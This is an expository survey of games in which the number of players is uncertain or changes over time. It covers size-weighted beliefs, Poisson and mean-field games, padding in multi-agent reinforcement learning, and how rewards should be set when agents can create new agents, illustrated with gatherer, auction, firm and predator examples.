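Before players can choose a best reply, they need a belief about how many others there are. Let fₙ be the probability that n players take part, as an outsider sees it before the draw, and let λ be the expected number of players. Imagine the game taking place on many separate days. Games with n players make up a fraction fₙ of the days, but each such day puts n people in the position of a player. Among all the occasions on which someone finds themselves in the game, the fraction that fall in games with n players is therefore

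hₙ = nfₙ/λ.

The formula gives the belief a player should hold if chance first draws the number of players and then draws each player's type independently. Milchtaich shows that this is the only case in which all players have the same belief about the number and types of the others.

Suppose the number of gatherers is two or three with equal probability. In 1,000 days, the 500 days with two gatherers give 1,000 turns at playing, and the 500 days with three give 1,500. A gatherer should therefore believe that there are three with probability 1,500/2,500 = 0.6. This agrees with the earlier calculation from a list of three named gatherers, but it needs no names. As before, a trip after a good signal is then worth −0.0576 if the others all follow their signals, so a gatherer should stay at home. With the outsider's probability of 0.5, the trip would be worth +0.032, so a gatherer should go.

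The group's total earnings show which calculation is right. When everyone follows their signal, two gatherers together earn an average of 0.48 a day, and three together lose an average of 0.624. If both kinds of day are equally common, the group loses an average of 0.072 a day. The policy looks profitable under the outsider's probabilities only because they give too little weight to each person on a three-gatherer day.

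The formula also gives the number of rivals a player should expect, which is λ − 1 + σ²/λ, where σ² is the variance of the number of players. When the number is certain, this is everyone else. For a given mean, a player should expect more rivals as the variance grows. The gatherers, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25, should each expect 1.6 others instead of 1.5.

### Poisson games

In Myerson's Poisson games, this correction takes an especially simple form. The number of players follows a Poisson distribution, so that fₙ = e^(−λ) λⁿ/n!. The probability that a player assigns to having k others is then

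hₖ₊₁ = (k + 1)fₖ₊₁/λ = e^(−λ) λᵏ/k! = fₖ.

If the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, a player's belief about the number of other players is the same as an outsider's belief about the total number of players. Myerson calls this property environmental equivalence. It holds because two effects cancel exactly: being in the game is evidence that the game is large, but the player doesn't count itself among the others.

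In a Poisson game, the numbers of players of different types are also independent. Learning that five players are of one type doesn't change the probabilities for how many are of another, whereas if exactly six people play, it leaves only one player of any other type. The numbers of players who choose each action are independent too, which makes expected payoffs much easier to calculate. Myerson shows that independence and environmental equivalence together imply that the numbers of each type are Poisson. The Poisson distribution is a natural approximation for a large pool of people who each take part rarely and independently, such as the visitors to a shop in a given hour.

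The gatherers' signals depend on the patch, so the numbers of good and bad signals are independent only once we fix its condition. A later version, the extended Poisson game, allows for a hidden state of this kind. Suppose the number of gatherers is Poisson with mean λ and each goes after a good signal with probability q. If the patch is rich, the number of others who go is Poisson with mean m = 0.8qλ. A gatherer's average share of the food is then 6(1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m, so a trip after a good signal is worth

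4.8(1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m − 2.4.

This is positive until m reaches about 1.59.

| Expected number of gatherers | Value of a trip if everyone follows their signal | Probability of going after a good signal in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.006 | 0.996 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 | −1.80 | 0.20 |

The same trip is worth 0.48 when exactly two gatherers are in the area and both know it. If the number is uncertain and only averages two, each gatherer expects two rivals instead of one, and the profit disappears. Once the expected number exceeds about two, the average number who go to a rich patch stays at 1.59, because each gatherer goes less often as the population grows.

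Uncertainty about the number of rivals can make players either more cautious or bolder. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022) studies firms that choose how much to produce without knowing how many competitors they have. Production is free, and the price is 1 minus total output but never below zero. If one firm is expected, each firm produces 0.4, whereas a firm that knew it was alone would produce 0.5. But the price floor also gives firms a reason to produce more. A firm earns nothing when many rivals appear, whatever it does, so it chooses its output for the cases in which few do. If three or more firms are expected, this effect outweighs the caution, and in every equilibrium each firm produces more than it would if the number were known.

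### Platforms, fake bidders and hackers

A recent application, *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026), uses the size of the population to choose between equilibria. In its example, people decide whether to join an online platform for practising a foreign language. Staying out is worth 0.6. Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. One person in seven always joins and one in seven never joins, so only the remaining five in seven have a decision to make.

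If the expected number of people is below 1.07, the undecided stay out even if they think all the other undecided will join. If it is above 6.41, they join even if they think only the enthusiasts will. Between these values, there are three equilibria: all the undecided join, none do, or each joins with some probability between 0 and 1.

De Sinopoli and colleagues then suppose that each person has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the expected number. Someone with a very high estimate will join regardless of what the others do. Someone with a slightly lower estimate knows this, which makes joining more attractive to them, and the reasoning spreads down to lower estimates. People with very low estimates stay out, and the same reasoning spreads upwards from them. As the errors shrink to zero, the two lines of reasoning meet at an expected number of about 2. Undecided people join above that number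 and stay out below it, so only one equilibrium remains. This result requires the gain from joining to grow with the number of participants, so it wouldn't settle which gatherer should go to a patch that rewards being alone.

Names can also be a problem because people can invent them. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) distinguishes buyers, the real people, from bidders, the identities taking part in an auction. A seller or a buyer may pose as extra bidders. If everyone knew the number of buyers, they would notice when there were too many bidders. Zeng therefore makes the number of buyers random and gives buyers the belief nfₙ/λ.

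In a first-price auction that reveals the number of bidders, the seller gains from inventing extra ones. Suppose each buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is no minimum price. A buyer who values the object at 60 bids 30 against one rival and 40 against two, so one fake rival adds 10 to the bid. Hiding the number of bidders removes this incentive, and a fake losing bid can't raise the price because the winner pays its own bid. Zeng proves that no auction that reveals the number of bidders can maximise revenue and also meet the paper's conditions against fake identities. Among auctions that hide the number, the first-price auction with a suitable minimum price is essentially the only one that can do both.

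*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses types to compare open computer systems with closed ones, which are harder to examine. A hacker's type consists of skill, motivation and whether the hacker reports flaws or exploits them. Exploiting a flaw usually brings in more than reporting it, so hackers who exploit flaws are more willing to put in the effort to examine a closed system. With enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have a flaw that such a hacker finds first.

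This result requires that somebody is likely to examine each system. If many hackers each choose a given system with a small probability, the number who examine it is approximately Poisson. If the expected number is five, the chance that nobody examines the system is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, so the result does not require an unrealistically large number of hackers.

### Very large populations

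As a population grows, the fraction of players of each type becomes nearly certain, and one person's effect on it becomes negligible. A mean-field game takes the limit of infinitely many players and replaces the other players with a distribution over individual states, such as the fraction of drivers on each road. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) names two assumptions behind the standard version: homogeneity, which means that all players face the same rules and costs, and anonymity, which means that the others affect a player only through their distribution.

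An equilibrium is a policy and a distribution that meet two conditions:

- **Optimality:** the policy is a best reply to the distribution.
- **Consistency:** if everyone follows the policy, the population has that distribution.

For example, suppose a very large group gathers food in a meadow that everyone can see and that regrows each night. Anyone who gathers must rest the next day. If a fraction x of the group gathers, each gatherer gets 6 − 9x units of food, at the usual cost of 2.4.

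In equilibrium, 60 per cent of the group are rested each morning, and each of them gathers with probability 2/3. So 40 per cent of the group go out and then rest the next day, which keeps the rested share at 60 per cent. With x = 0.4, a trip brings in 2.4 units of food, which exactly offsets what a player loses by going, so nobody gains by going more or less often.

One way to look for such an equilibrium is to find the best reply to a distribution, work out the distribution that reply produces, and repeat. This fails in the meadow. If nobody gathers, the best reply is to go whenever rested. If everyone does this, half the group is out each day in the long run and a trip loses 0.9, so the best reply is to stay at home, and the cycle starts again. Laurière notes that such procedures converge only under certain conditions and that averaging over past rounds can help. In the meadow, averaging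 moves the fraction who gather towards 0.4.

Under suitable conditions, a mean-field equilibrium policy is also an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with N players, with ε shrinking to 0 as N grows. Size matters because each player has less effect on the others in a larger group. In the meadow, one extra gatherer reduces everyone's food by 9/N, which is 0.009 in a group of 1,000 but 3 in a group of three.

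This approximation makes the problem much smaller. Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) apply it to traffic in *Markov Population Potential Game*, where a driver's reward and next position may depend on every other driver's position and actions. With 1,000 drivers and 100 locations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to place named drivers, but 100 fractions, each giving the share of drivers at one location, are enough to describe the crowd.

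### Entry, exit and branching

The standard mean-field game has a very large population whose size doesn't change during play. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in several ways. In some models, each player chooses when to leave, which mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem. In others, players leave when their state reaches a boundary, as a firm might when it runs out of money.

*Propagation of carbon price shocks through the value chain* (2025) describes work on conventional and renewable electricity producers that enter or leave a market. The usual equations are difficult because the states in which a producer should leave are unknown. One solution is to optimise directly over the flow of the population through time. The rules of movement are then linear constraints, so each player's stopping problem becomes a linear program.

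Iijima and Oyama (2025) keep the population size constant while its members change. New agents arrive at random to replace those who leave, and each makes one irreversible choice on arrival. A list of lasting players represents this turnover poorly, but a count of players by type stays the same when a newcomer replaces someone of the same type.

*Mean Field Games with Branching* (Claisse, Ren and Tan, 2019) lets the population size change too. Each player leaves at a random time, and zero or more new players take its place. The rate at which a player leaves can depend on its position, its action and the rest of the population. The new players start where it left, and their number can depend on that position and on the population.

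The distribution of players then no longer has to add up to 1. If each player leaves at a rate of 0.1 per day and is replaced by two newcomers, the expected population grows by a factor of e^(0.1t) in t days, so after ten days it is about 2.7 times its original size. Claisse and colleagues divide the number of players at each position by the total number at the start, so players respond to growth in the population as well as to changes in its composition.

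Each player minimises its own cost until it leaves and ignores its successors' costs. Claisse and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. For a simpler version of the model, they also show that this equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium for a large finite population.

Their construction does label the players, but only to keep track of descent. The second successor of player 3 is player 32, for example, and that player's first successor is player 321. The set of labels is infinite, and a player's costs don't depend on its label.

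### The price of leaving out names

When players are not named, those of the same type must follow the same strategy. Zeng quotes Myerson's remark that "population uncertainty forces us to treat players symmetrically". De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni explain that two people of the same type have no commonly known feature that could lead others to expect them to behave differently.

Counting types removes some equilibria that a small group might well use. When a trip subtracts 3.6 from a gatherer's payoff, two named gatherers can agree that one follows its signal and the other stays at home. If the gatherers are unnamed, only the random equilibrium remains, in which both have an average payoff of 0. The modeller could add types such as "lives near the patch", but giving every gatherer its own type would bring back the list of individual players.

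A mediator can sometimes restore the missing arrangement by privately telling one gatherer, picked at random, to follow its signal. Milchtaich's definition of correlated equilibrium allows players of the same type to receive different instructions. But if the mediator learns who is present only from the players' own reports, a player might gain by hiding, so the equilibrium must give players no reason to hide.

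Many of these models also leave out time. Players in Milchtaich's and Myerson's games choose once. De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues acknowledge that their game between firms is not dynamic, though they suggest it could form part of a longer game. Bernhard and Deschamps's games with random arrivals have identical players and many steps, but every player can see the state and the current number of players.

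Mean-field games model play over time, but they assume that no player alone affects the distribution of the population (*Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, 2025). This assumption suits drivers in a city but not the original gatherers, since a single trip empties their patch for everyone. Laurière describes extensions with one major player whose actions affect the whole population, but the model then has to single that player out.

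Private histories are harder to include. A gatherer who emptied the patch yesterday should behave differently from one who stayed at home, even if both have a good signal today. The modeller can make the history part of the type, as the meadow example does with "rested" and "tired". But by the tenth morning, a gatherer in the original game has seen ten signals and made nine choices, so there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible histories. Keeping a count for each saves little when there are only three gatherers.

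Modellers therefore often assume that players remember nothing. *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium* (Kato and Kobayashi, 2026) models cells that gather into clusters by following chemicals they release. Each cell responds only to current conditions at its own position and to the chemical levels there and at neighbouring positions. The cells have no memory of their own, but the chemicals serve as a shared memory outside them.

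Lifted POSGs keep both time and private histories, but they require a fixed set of agents. In *Lifting Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Karabulut and Braun divide the agents into groups and use one representative for each. The modeller describes each group's part in the game only once, so the size of the model no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their example is a medical system with thousands of nanoscale devices of a few kinds, some of which detect signs of disease while others deliver medicine.

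Agents in the same group must meet three conditions. First, they must have the same actions, observations and reward function. Second, swapping two agents' actions, or their observations, must leave the probabilities and rewards unchanged. Third, each agent's effects must be separable from those of the rest of its group, so that the probabilities are products of one factor per agent and the rewards are sums of one term per agent.

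The gatherers don't meet these conditions. When one goes to a rich patch and the other waits, they earn 3.6 and 0, so they don't have the same reward for the same joint action. Pooling the harvest gives them the same reward, but that reward still isn't the sum of a separate contribution from each gatherer. One trip to a rich patch earns the pair 3.6, so two separate contributions would add up to 7.2, but two trips earn only 1.2 because the gatherers compete for the same food.

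## Does a fixed list of possible players lose anything?

Existence proofs for a fixed set of players still apply if the modeller lists every potential player and the list is finite. Critics object to the list's effects on players' beliefs, on the size of the game and on programs that learn to play it. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and some concern a wasteful way of using the list rather than the list itself.

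### One player or a million

In Milchtaich's example of a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million, the usual model of private information gives players the wrong belief about how many players there are, because of how it represents what they know. Each player has an information partition, which sorts the possible states of the world into groups, and the player can't tell apart the states within a group. A player's belief is the prior, updated on the group that contains the true state.

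The players in the example know only the rules, so each has a single group containing both states. Each therefore still assigns the prior probability of 1/2 to there being a million players, although anyone who is playing should be almost certain that others are playing too.

A list of names fixes this. Suppose the modeller writes down a million names and, if the game has only one player, picks a name at random. Each partition now has two groups, "I am playing" and "I am not". In any such model, a player's beliefs must average out to the prior, so with only one group, the belief that there are a million players has to be 1/2. With two groups, someone who is playing is almost certain that there are a million players, while someone who isn't playing knows that there are not, and the average is still 1/2.

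Drawing the names at random also gave the gatherers the correct belief of 0.6 that all three are in the area. But this result depends on how the modeller decides which named gatherers are present. Suppose instead that gatherers 1 and 2 are always there and gatherer 3 comes on half the days, so the total is still two or three with equal probability. Gatherers 1 and 2 now assign probability 0.5 to all three being there, while gatherer 3, when present, is certain of it.

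At the original cost of 2.4, this changes the solution. If everyone follows their signal, a trip after a good signal is worth 0.032 to gatherer 1, and more if the others go less often. Gatherers 1 and 2 therefore always follow their signals. Gatherer 3 would lose 0.416 on the trip, so it stays at home, and this is the only equilibrium. Under the random draw, there is an equilibrium in which each gatherer goes with probability 0.97 after a good signal.

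The difference is correct if gatherer 3 is an occasional visitor, but if the modeller knows only that two or three identical gatherers turn up, the difference comes only from the numbering. A fair draw avoids this problem whenever the number of players has an upper limit. Milchtaich credits this result to McAfee and McMillan's 1987 work on auctions.

### Why an endless list can't treat everyone alike

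Without an upper limit, a fair draw is impossible. Suppose the list of names 1, 2, 3, … never ends, and that the number of people who play has a finite mean λ but no maximum. Let fₙ be the probability that n people play, and rᵢ the probability that player i is one of the players. Suppose that everyone who plays has the same belief hₙ that there are n players in total. Milchtaich's proof that this can't happen comes down to four steps:

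1. The probability that n people play and player i is among them is rᵢhₙ.
2. Add this up over all names. The rᵢ add up to λ, the expected number of players. A game with n players enters the sum n times, once for each of them. So λhₙ = nfₙ, which is the size-weighted belief from before.
3. The event in step 1 can't be more probable than the event that n people play, so rᵢhₙ ≤ fₙ. Substituting nfₙ/λ for hₙ gives rᵢn ≤ λ for every n that can occur.
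4. Since n has no maximum, rᵢ must be 0 for every player. But then the rᵢ add up to 0 instead of λ, which is a contradiction.

Under a common belief, player i's chance of taking part in a game with n players has to be rᵢn/λ, where rᵢ is the player's overall chance of playing and λ is the mean number of players. If λ is 2 and player 1 plays half the time, that chance is n/4, which is more than 1 in a game with five players. With a fair draw from a list of M names, the chance is n/M, which reaches 1 only when everybody on the list plays.

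If people are numbered in order of arrival, a player's number affects how many others they expect to be present. Suppose n people arrive with probability 1/2ⁿ and take the numbers 1 to n. Player 1 is always present and expects one other player. Player 10 is present only if at least ten people arrive, so they expect ten others.

Giving each name several possible types, including a dummy type for being absent, doesn't help, because each name still adds at most one player to a game. A continuum of names does help, for example if each arrival receives a random number between 0 and 1 as its name. Every particular name then has probability 0, but step 4 no longer produces a contradiction, because probabilities can't be added up over uncountably many names. However, each named player's average reward over all games is 0 whatever its policy, so the Nash condition has to be reworded to use a player's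 expected reward given that it is in the game.

The impossibility result applies only to infinite lists of players. The definition of a POSG requires a finite list, which always allows a fair draw. A game with an infinite list can still have an equilibrium, since Milchtaich's existence theorem allows countably many types and a type can stand for one named person. However, an infinite list cannot give identical people identical beliefs.

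### How much larger the game becomes

A list of ten gatherers gives 1,024 joint actions and 1,048,576 deterministic joint policies for a single day. If only three of the ten are present, 8 joint actions and 64 joint policies are enough. Each of those 64 policies appears 16,384 times in the full set, differing only in the instructions for the seven absent gatherers.

The modeller can avoid much of this duplication. In Sharma and colleagues' conversion, an absent agent's only action is to do nothing, so three gatherers have 8 joint actions regardless of the list's length. The state still has to record who is present, and ten names allow 1,024 groups. If only the number of gatherers matters, the state needs only 11 values, from 0 to 10.

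Absences also increase the number of situations a policy has to cover. If a gatherer may be away on any of three days and receives a blank observation when it is away, it has to respond to 26 sequences ending in a signal instead of 14. This raises the number of deterministic policies from 16,384 to about 67 million. Some of this growth would occur even without a fixed list, because a gatherer that comes and goes has more situations to plan for.

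Eck and colleagues show how much the encoding affects the size of the problem. They model each neighbour's presence separately, so the problem grows only linearly. They also count how many agents of each type take each action, without recording which agents do. Their largest simulations have 50 agents and 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint actions, which is what four actions per agent would give. If all 50 agents were of one type, there would be only 23,426 possible sets of counts.

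All these agents come from a fixed list, so having a list does not by itself make the problem grow exponentially. Linear growth still slows planning. Eck and colleagues point out that the running time of some planning methods grows at least quadratically with the number of neighbours. Others must simulate every neighbour's comings and goings, so they examine fewer possible futures in the same time. Counting agents also does little to shrink the problem if agents of the same type have different private histories that affect their actions.

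### What padding does to learning

Cohen and colleagues tested how padding affects learning in their simple task of averaging up to ten numbers. An ordinary network, in which every input feeds into every unit of the next layer, needed more examples when more of the ten places could be empty. A network that used attention and received only the actual numbers, without padding, learned faster. But the padded task became much easier when every example had the same number of empty places. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from variation in the number of empty places than from the empty places themselves.

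Their experiments with teams also suggest this. Two of the four test problems have no births or deaths, so there is nothing to pad, and the attention-based method learned only slightly faster than the ordinary one. Its lead was much larger in Dungeon Escape and in Baton Pass, where an agent has to collect food and press a button to create the next agent. The problems differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weak at best. The padded method also found the best policy eventually, so padding delayed learning but did not prevent it.

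Padding can also make learning unstable. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated game in which many agents die early, so 90 per cent of the data from the last quarter of a game is often padding. A training step that uses 1,000 entries then learns from only about 100 real ones, and this number fluctuates. The organisers solved the problem by changing how their program stores data so that it leaves out the padding, without needing a different model of the game.

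A program can also keep the padding and use a mask to ignore it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, De Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated teams of one to eight drones to collect data from ground sensors. One version used an ordinary network and filled empty places with −1, while the other combined attention with a mask.

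| | Padding only | Attention and mask |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps until 90 per cent of missions succeeded | 9.8 million | 5.3 million |
| Success at the end of training | nearly 100 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |
| Average time per mission | 7.2 seconds longer | 7.2 seconds shorter |
| Success with a single drone | 6.5 points higher | 6.5 points lower |

Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these differences. In this task, both also worked with up to 20 drones, although neither had trained with more than eight. Each drone observed at most its seven nearest neighbours, so its input stayed the same length as the team grew.

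When drones broke down during missions, a policy trained with teams of different sizes kept succeeding, even though no drone had failed during its training. A policy trained only with teams of five did much worse as breakdowns became more frequent.

### PLATO's wildfire experiments

Saleh Abadi and colleagues argue that padding imposes artificial limits, and their learning method, PLATO, doesn't use it. They tested PLATO on simulated wildfires, with three firefighters on grids of 2 × 3 or 3 × 3 cells and six on a 4 × 4 grid. The firefighters can't move, and at each of 100 steps, each one fights a fire within range or does nothing. Putting out a fire of size s brings a reward of 2ˢ, and letting it burn out brings a penalty of 2ˢ.

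In the closed version, no new fires start and nobody runs out of suppressant. In the most open version, fires spread to neighbouring cells and also start at random. Firefighters who run out of suppressant leave to refill, and each attempt to refill succeeds with probability 0.6. Two versions in between have either spreading fires or random ones.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared PLATO with three other learning methods and several simple rules. Two of the learning methods, DGN and DICG, represent the agents as a network of connections and use padding. The third, MOHITO, was designed for changing tasks and doesn't use padding. The table gives average returns over 150 runs for the learning methods and two of the rules.

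| Method | Padding | 3 × 3, closed | 3 × 3, most open | 4 × 4, closed | 4 × 4, most open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | no | 8.0 | 80.5 | 12.0 | 149.4 |
| DICG | yes | 8.0 | 40.8 | 12.0 | 74.4 |
| DGN | yes | 7.6 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 64.2 |
| MOHITO | no | 8.0 | 47.2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| fight the weakest fire | – | 8.0 | 37.4 | 12.0 | 49.4 |
| fight the strongest fire | – | 8.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 80.6 |

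PLATO's lead in the open versions is large, but the experiments don't show that it comes from avoiding padding. MOHITO also avoids padding, yet it scored below DICG, which pads, in eight of the nine combinations of grid and open version. On the larger grid in the most open version, the rule of fighting the strongest fire beat all three rival learning methods, so those methods may have learned badly. PLATO also differs from them in how it chooses actions and how it trains. DGN and DICG pad their whole observations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of missing firefighters from that of missing fires.

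A direct test would be to train PLATO with and without padding and keep everything else the same. Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared four variants of PLATO, but none of them uses padding. The variants differ in whether the network has a memory and how it scores fires.

PLATO's trained policies had mixed results on grids they had not seen before. After training on the 3 × 3 grid, PLATO did best in all three open versions on a 5 × 5 grid. On the 4 × 4 grid with random fires, however, it earned 49.2 and DICG earned 61.9. After training on the 2 × 3 grid, PLATO earned only 13.7 in the most open version of the 4 × 4 grid, compared with 48.7 for DICG.

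These tests changed the grid and the fires but kept the same team of three, so they don't show how well PLATO performs with more firefighters than it trained with. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that its network gives a definite output for any number of agents and tasks, but this doesn't guarantee a good output. In all the experiments, firefighters who leave may return and no new ones join. In Saleh Abadi and Soh's terms, this is absence rather than turnover, so a list of three or six names would cover everyone who takes part.

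### When a cap is harmless

Defenders of the list reply that every real system has a cap on the number of players. A patch can feed a limited number of people, and a computer can run a limited number of programs. With a cap, the impossibility result doesn't apply, because it requires a number of players with no upper limit. But the modeller still doesn't know how long the list should be, or whether a shorter one would give the same solution.

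For a single day, the modeller can check how likely a player thinks the game is to exceed the cap. Suppose the number of gatherers is Poisson distributed with a mean of 2, and the list has ten names. An outsider puts the chance of more than ten gatherers at about 8 in a million. A gatherer who is present puts it at about 47 in a million, because a gatherer is more likely to be in a larger game. Leaving these cases out changes the value of a trip by less than 0.0003.

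But the outsider's probability can be badly misleading. Suppose a game has a million players with probability 1/1,000 and one player otherwise. Anyone who finds themselves playing should be 99.9 per cent sure that they are in the million-player game, yet a modeller might drop that game as too unlikely to matter.

In a long game, discounting can make a cap on the number of players harmless to those who start the game. Suppose two gatherers start, at most one newcomer arrives each day, and the discount factor is 0.95. A list of 202 names can't run out in the first 200 days, and whatever happens after that is worth at most about 0.0025 to the first two gatherers. But someone who arrives on day 199 and discounts from their own first day may care a lot about whether others can still join.

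Steady turnover is harder to handle with a fixed list. The list keeps growing unless newcomers reuse the numbers of players who have left, and if they do, the modeller has to stop them from inheriting those players' memories. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) studies agents who repeatedly choose among options whose average rewards they don't know. It notes that recent work on open multi-agent systems assumes a fixed pool of bounded size, and that dropping such assumptions changes both the objective and the learning process. For example, newcomers with inaccurate prior information make learning more uncertain.

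A cap can also change behaviour when players create other players. In Sharma and colleagues' game, with a cap of three and two gatherers alive, only one more can ever join. If a parent can choose the newcomer's abilities, each gatherer may want to spawn first to stop the other from taking the last place. The cap, not the patch, creates this incentive. The modeller can detect it by raising the cap, solving the game again and checking whether behaviour changes at the population sizes that actually occur.

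## Whose payoff counts when players can create players?

The gatherers' rewards determine whether a trip to the patch is worthwhile, but not whether there should be another gatherer. If players can create players, the modeller must also specify what a new player is rewarded for, what its creator gains, and whether to judge a group by its total return or its return per member.

### Total return and return per member

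In a team of fixed size n, the total return is n times the return per member, so anything that raises one raises the other. A designer who gives all agents the same reward never has to choose which to maximize. If the agents' actions can change n, they can raise the total by adding members, even if the return per member falls.

In the one-day gatherers' game with the original cost of 2.4, a lone gatherer who follows its signal earns 1.2 a day on average. If it creates a second gatherer at no cost and both then follow their signals, the result depends on how much food each gets when both go to a rich patch.

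| Gatherers | Food for each if both go | Average payoff per member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| two | 3 (they split the 6) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| two | 5 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| two | 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If the two gatherers split the yield, adding the second lowers both the total return and the return per member. If each receives the full 6 units, the total doubles and the return per member stays the same, so even a tiny cost of creation would lower the return per member. If each receives 5 units, the two standards conflict because the total rises while the return per member falls.

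The effect of a new player on the average payoff also depends on how the changing population is modelled. If the model has a fixed list of potential players, absent players count and earn 0, so the average is the total divided by a constant. With two names on the list and 5 units of food each, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.88 when the second gatherer appears. If the model includes only the players who are present, the average falls from 1.2 to 0.88. Maximizing the average payoff therefore favours adding the second gatherer in the first model but not in the second, although both describe the same game.

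The answer changes again if newcomers decide for themselves. An outsider who earns nothing elsewhere would join the lone gatherer and split the yield, leaving the first gatherer with less. *Facing the crowd* describes this conflict in animals, where a group's members may do best to repel a newcomer who would still gain by joining. Male dunnocks, for example, often can't keep other males off their territories. According to *The evolution of group size and kin structure in complex societies*, most earlier models let outsiders take any vacancy they found, even if the group would suffer. At the patch, free entry would reduce the total from 1.2 to 0.48 with a second gatherer and, in the symmetric equilibrium, to zero with a third.

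Economists worked out the consequences of the per-member standard for firms run by their workers. In *Labor-Managed Firms*, Putterman traces the idea to a 1958 model by Ward, in which the firm chooses its size to maximise income per worker. Suppose L workers produce 10√L units and the firm has a fixed cost of 20. At a price of 1, income per worker is highest with 16 workers, who get 1.25 each. If the price doubles, it is highest with only 4, who get 5 each. Output falls from 40 to 20 when buyers want more, because a smaller group can now cover the fixed cost and each extra member means splitting the surplus among more people.

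Real cooperatives don't seem to behave this way. Putterman reports that Chinese collective farms produced more when the government raised prices. A careful study of American plywood cooperatives, which Putterman also cites, rejected the backward response, although their output reacted less to prices than that of ordinary firms. Members may be reluctant to vote for expulsions when they could be expelled themselves. Ward's model leaves out the workers who have to leave, and a modeller who adopts the per-member standard likewise leaves out the players who are never created.

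### What the creator gains

Let w be the weight a creator puts on the payoff of the player it creates, relative to its own. A creator with w = 0 considers only itself, and one with w = 1 maximises the pair's total. With 5 units of food each, creating a second gatherer is worthwhile if 0.88 + 0.88w exceeds 1.2, so w must be above 0.36.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) takes such weights from genetics. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum, over all living agents, of the fraction of genes it shares with them. An exact copy counts as much as the agent itself, and a child with half its genes counts about half as much. The learning method averages the relatives' value estimates instead of adding them, because families grow and shrink. The reward itself is still a sum over living relatives, so the averaging doesn't turn the goal into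 a return per member.

Firms that set up independent divisions have a simpler reason to create players, because they keep the divisions' profits. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, the price is 1 minus total output, and every division chooses its output to maximise its own profit. With m divisions in the market, each earns 1/(m + 1)².

| Divisions of firm 1 and firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
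|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Splitting in two raises firm 1's total profit but cuts its profit per division from 0.111 to 0.063. The gain comes at firm 2's expense, because two competing divisions produce more than one and firm 2 responds by producing less. *Divide and conquer* shows that when only one firm can split, it does, and the outcome is the same as if it had committed to its output before its rivals chose theirs. When all firms can split, Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, find that every firm forms extra units in equilibrium even though this is costly, which lowers the firms' profits and raises social welfare.

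A player who ignores its successors, as in the branching games of Claisse and colleagues, can behave differently from one who plans for its whole line. Suppose that staying costs a player 1 a day, that two successors replace each player who leaves, and that players can affect how soon they leave. A player who minimises only its own cost tries to leave early, while one who minimises the total cost of its line tries to delay being replaced, because replacement doubles the daily cost. Claisse and colleagues point out that the two problems are not equivalent, which makes their existence proof harder.

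### Predators that can add to their number

Sharma and colleagues tested how learning agents respond to these incentives. In their predator-prey task, predators hunt 42 prey on a 21 × 21 grid, and it takes two predators to catch one. Each run starts with 2 predators, which can create more up to a cap of 10, and ends after 100 steps or when no prey are left. All living predators receive the same reward at each step, under one of two rules:

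- **Size-inverse payoff:** the predators divide the 5 points for each capture among themselves. Creating a predator costs the team 10.
- **Size-constant payoff:** every predator receives the full 5 points for each capture. Creating a predator costs the team 50.

In both cases, the predators alive at the time share the cost of creation, and each living predator also pays 0.01 per step.

Under the first rule, creating a player can raise the team's total return while lowering the return per member. Suppose two predators would catch 20 prey and earn 50 points each. Ignoring the step cost, creating a third predator at the start raises the team's total if it leads to more than 2 extra captures. But the two creators are worse off unless it leads to at least 13, because each loses 5 points to create it and then receives a third of the capture points instead of half.

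Under the second rule, the total counts each capture once for every predator alive. A third predator that contributes nothing would raise the team's total from 200 to 250, after the cost of 50, but reduce each of its two creators' payoffs from 100 to 75. As in the gatherers' case of 6 units each, the total grows because more players collect the same reward. The creators gain only if the newcomer leads to more than 5 extra captures.

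Sharma and colleagues compared four learning methods. Independent Q-learning (IQL) and PPO train each agent on its own return. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' estimated values and train the sum to match the team's total. MAPPO extends PPO with an estimate of future reward that uses all agents' information during training.

With the size-inverse payoff, agents trained on their own return had little incentive to create predators, even when more predators would have raised the total return. VDN created about six, fewer than the cap allowed, and did well on the total. Sharma and colleagues compare the methods by that total, so an agent trained on its own return may score badly when it follows its reward and doesn't create a competitor.

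With the size-constant payoff, VDN and MAPPO easily learned to fill the team to the cap, while IQL and PPO did not. Sharma and colleagues report that the return per member was also highest with the maximum number of predators, so IQL and PPO fell short because they failed to learn what was best for their own agents, not because they had different goals.

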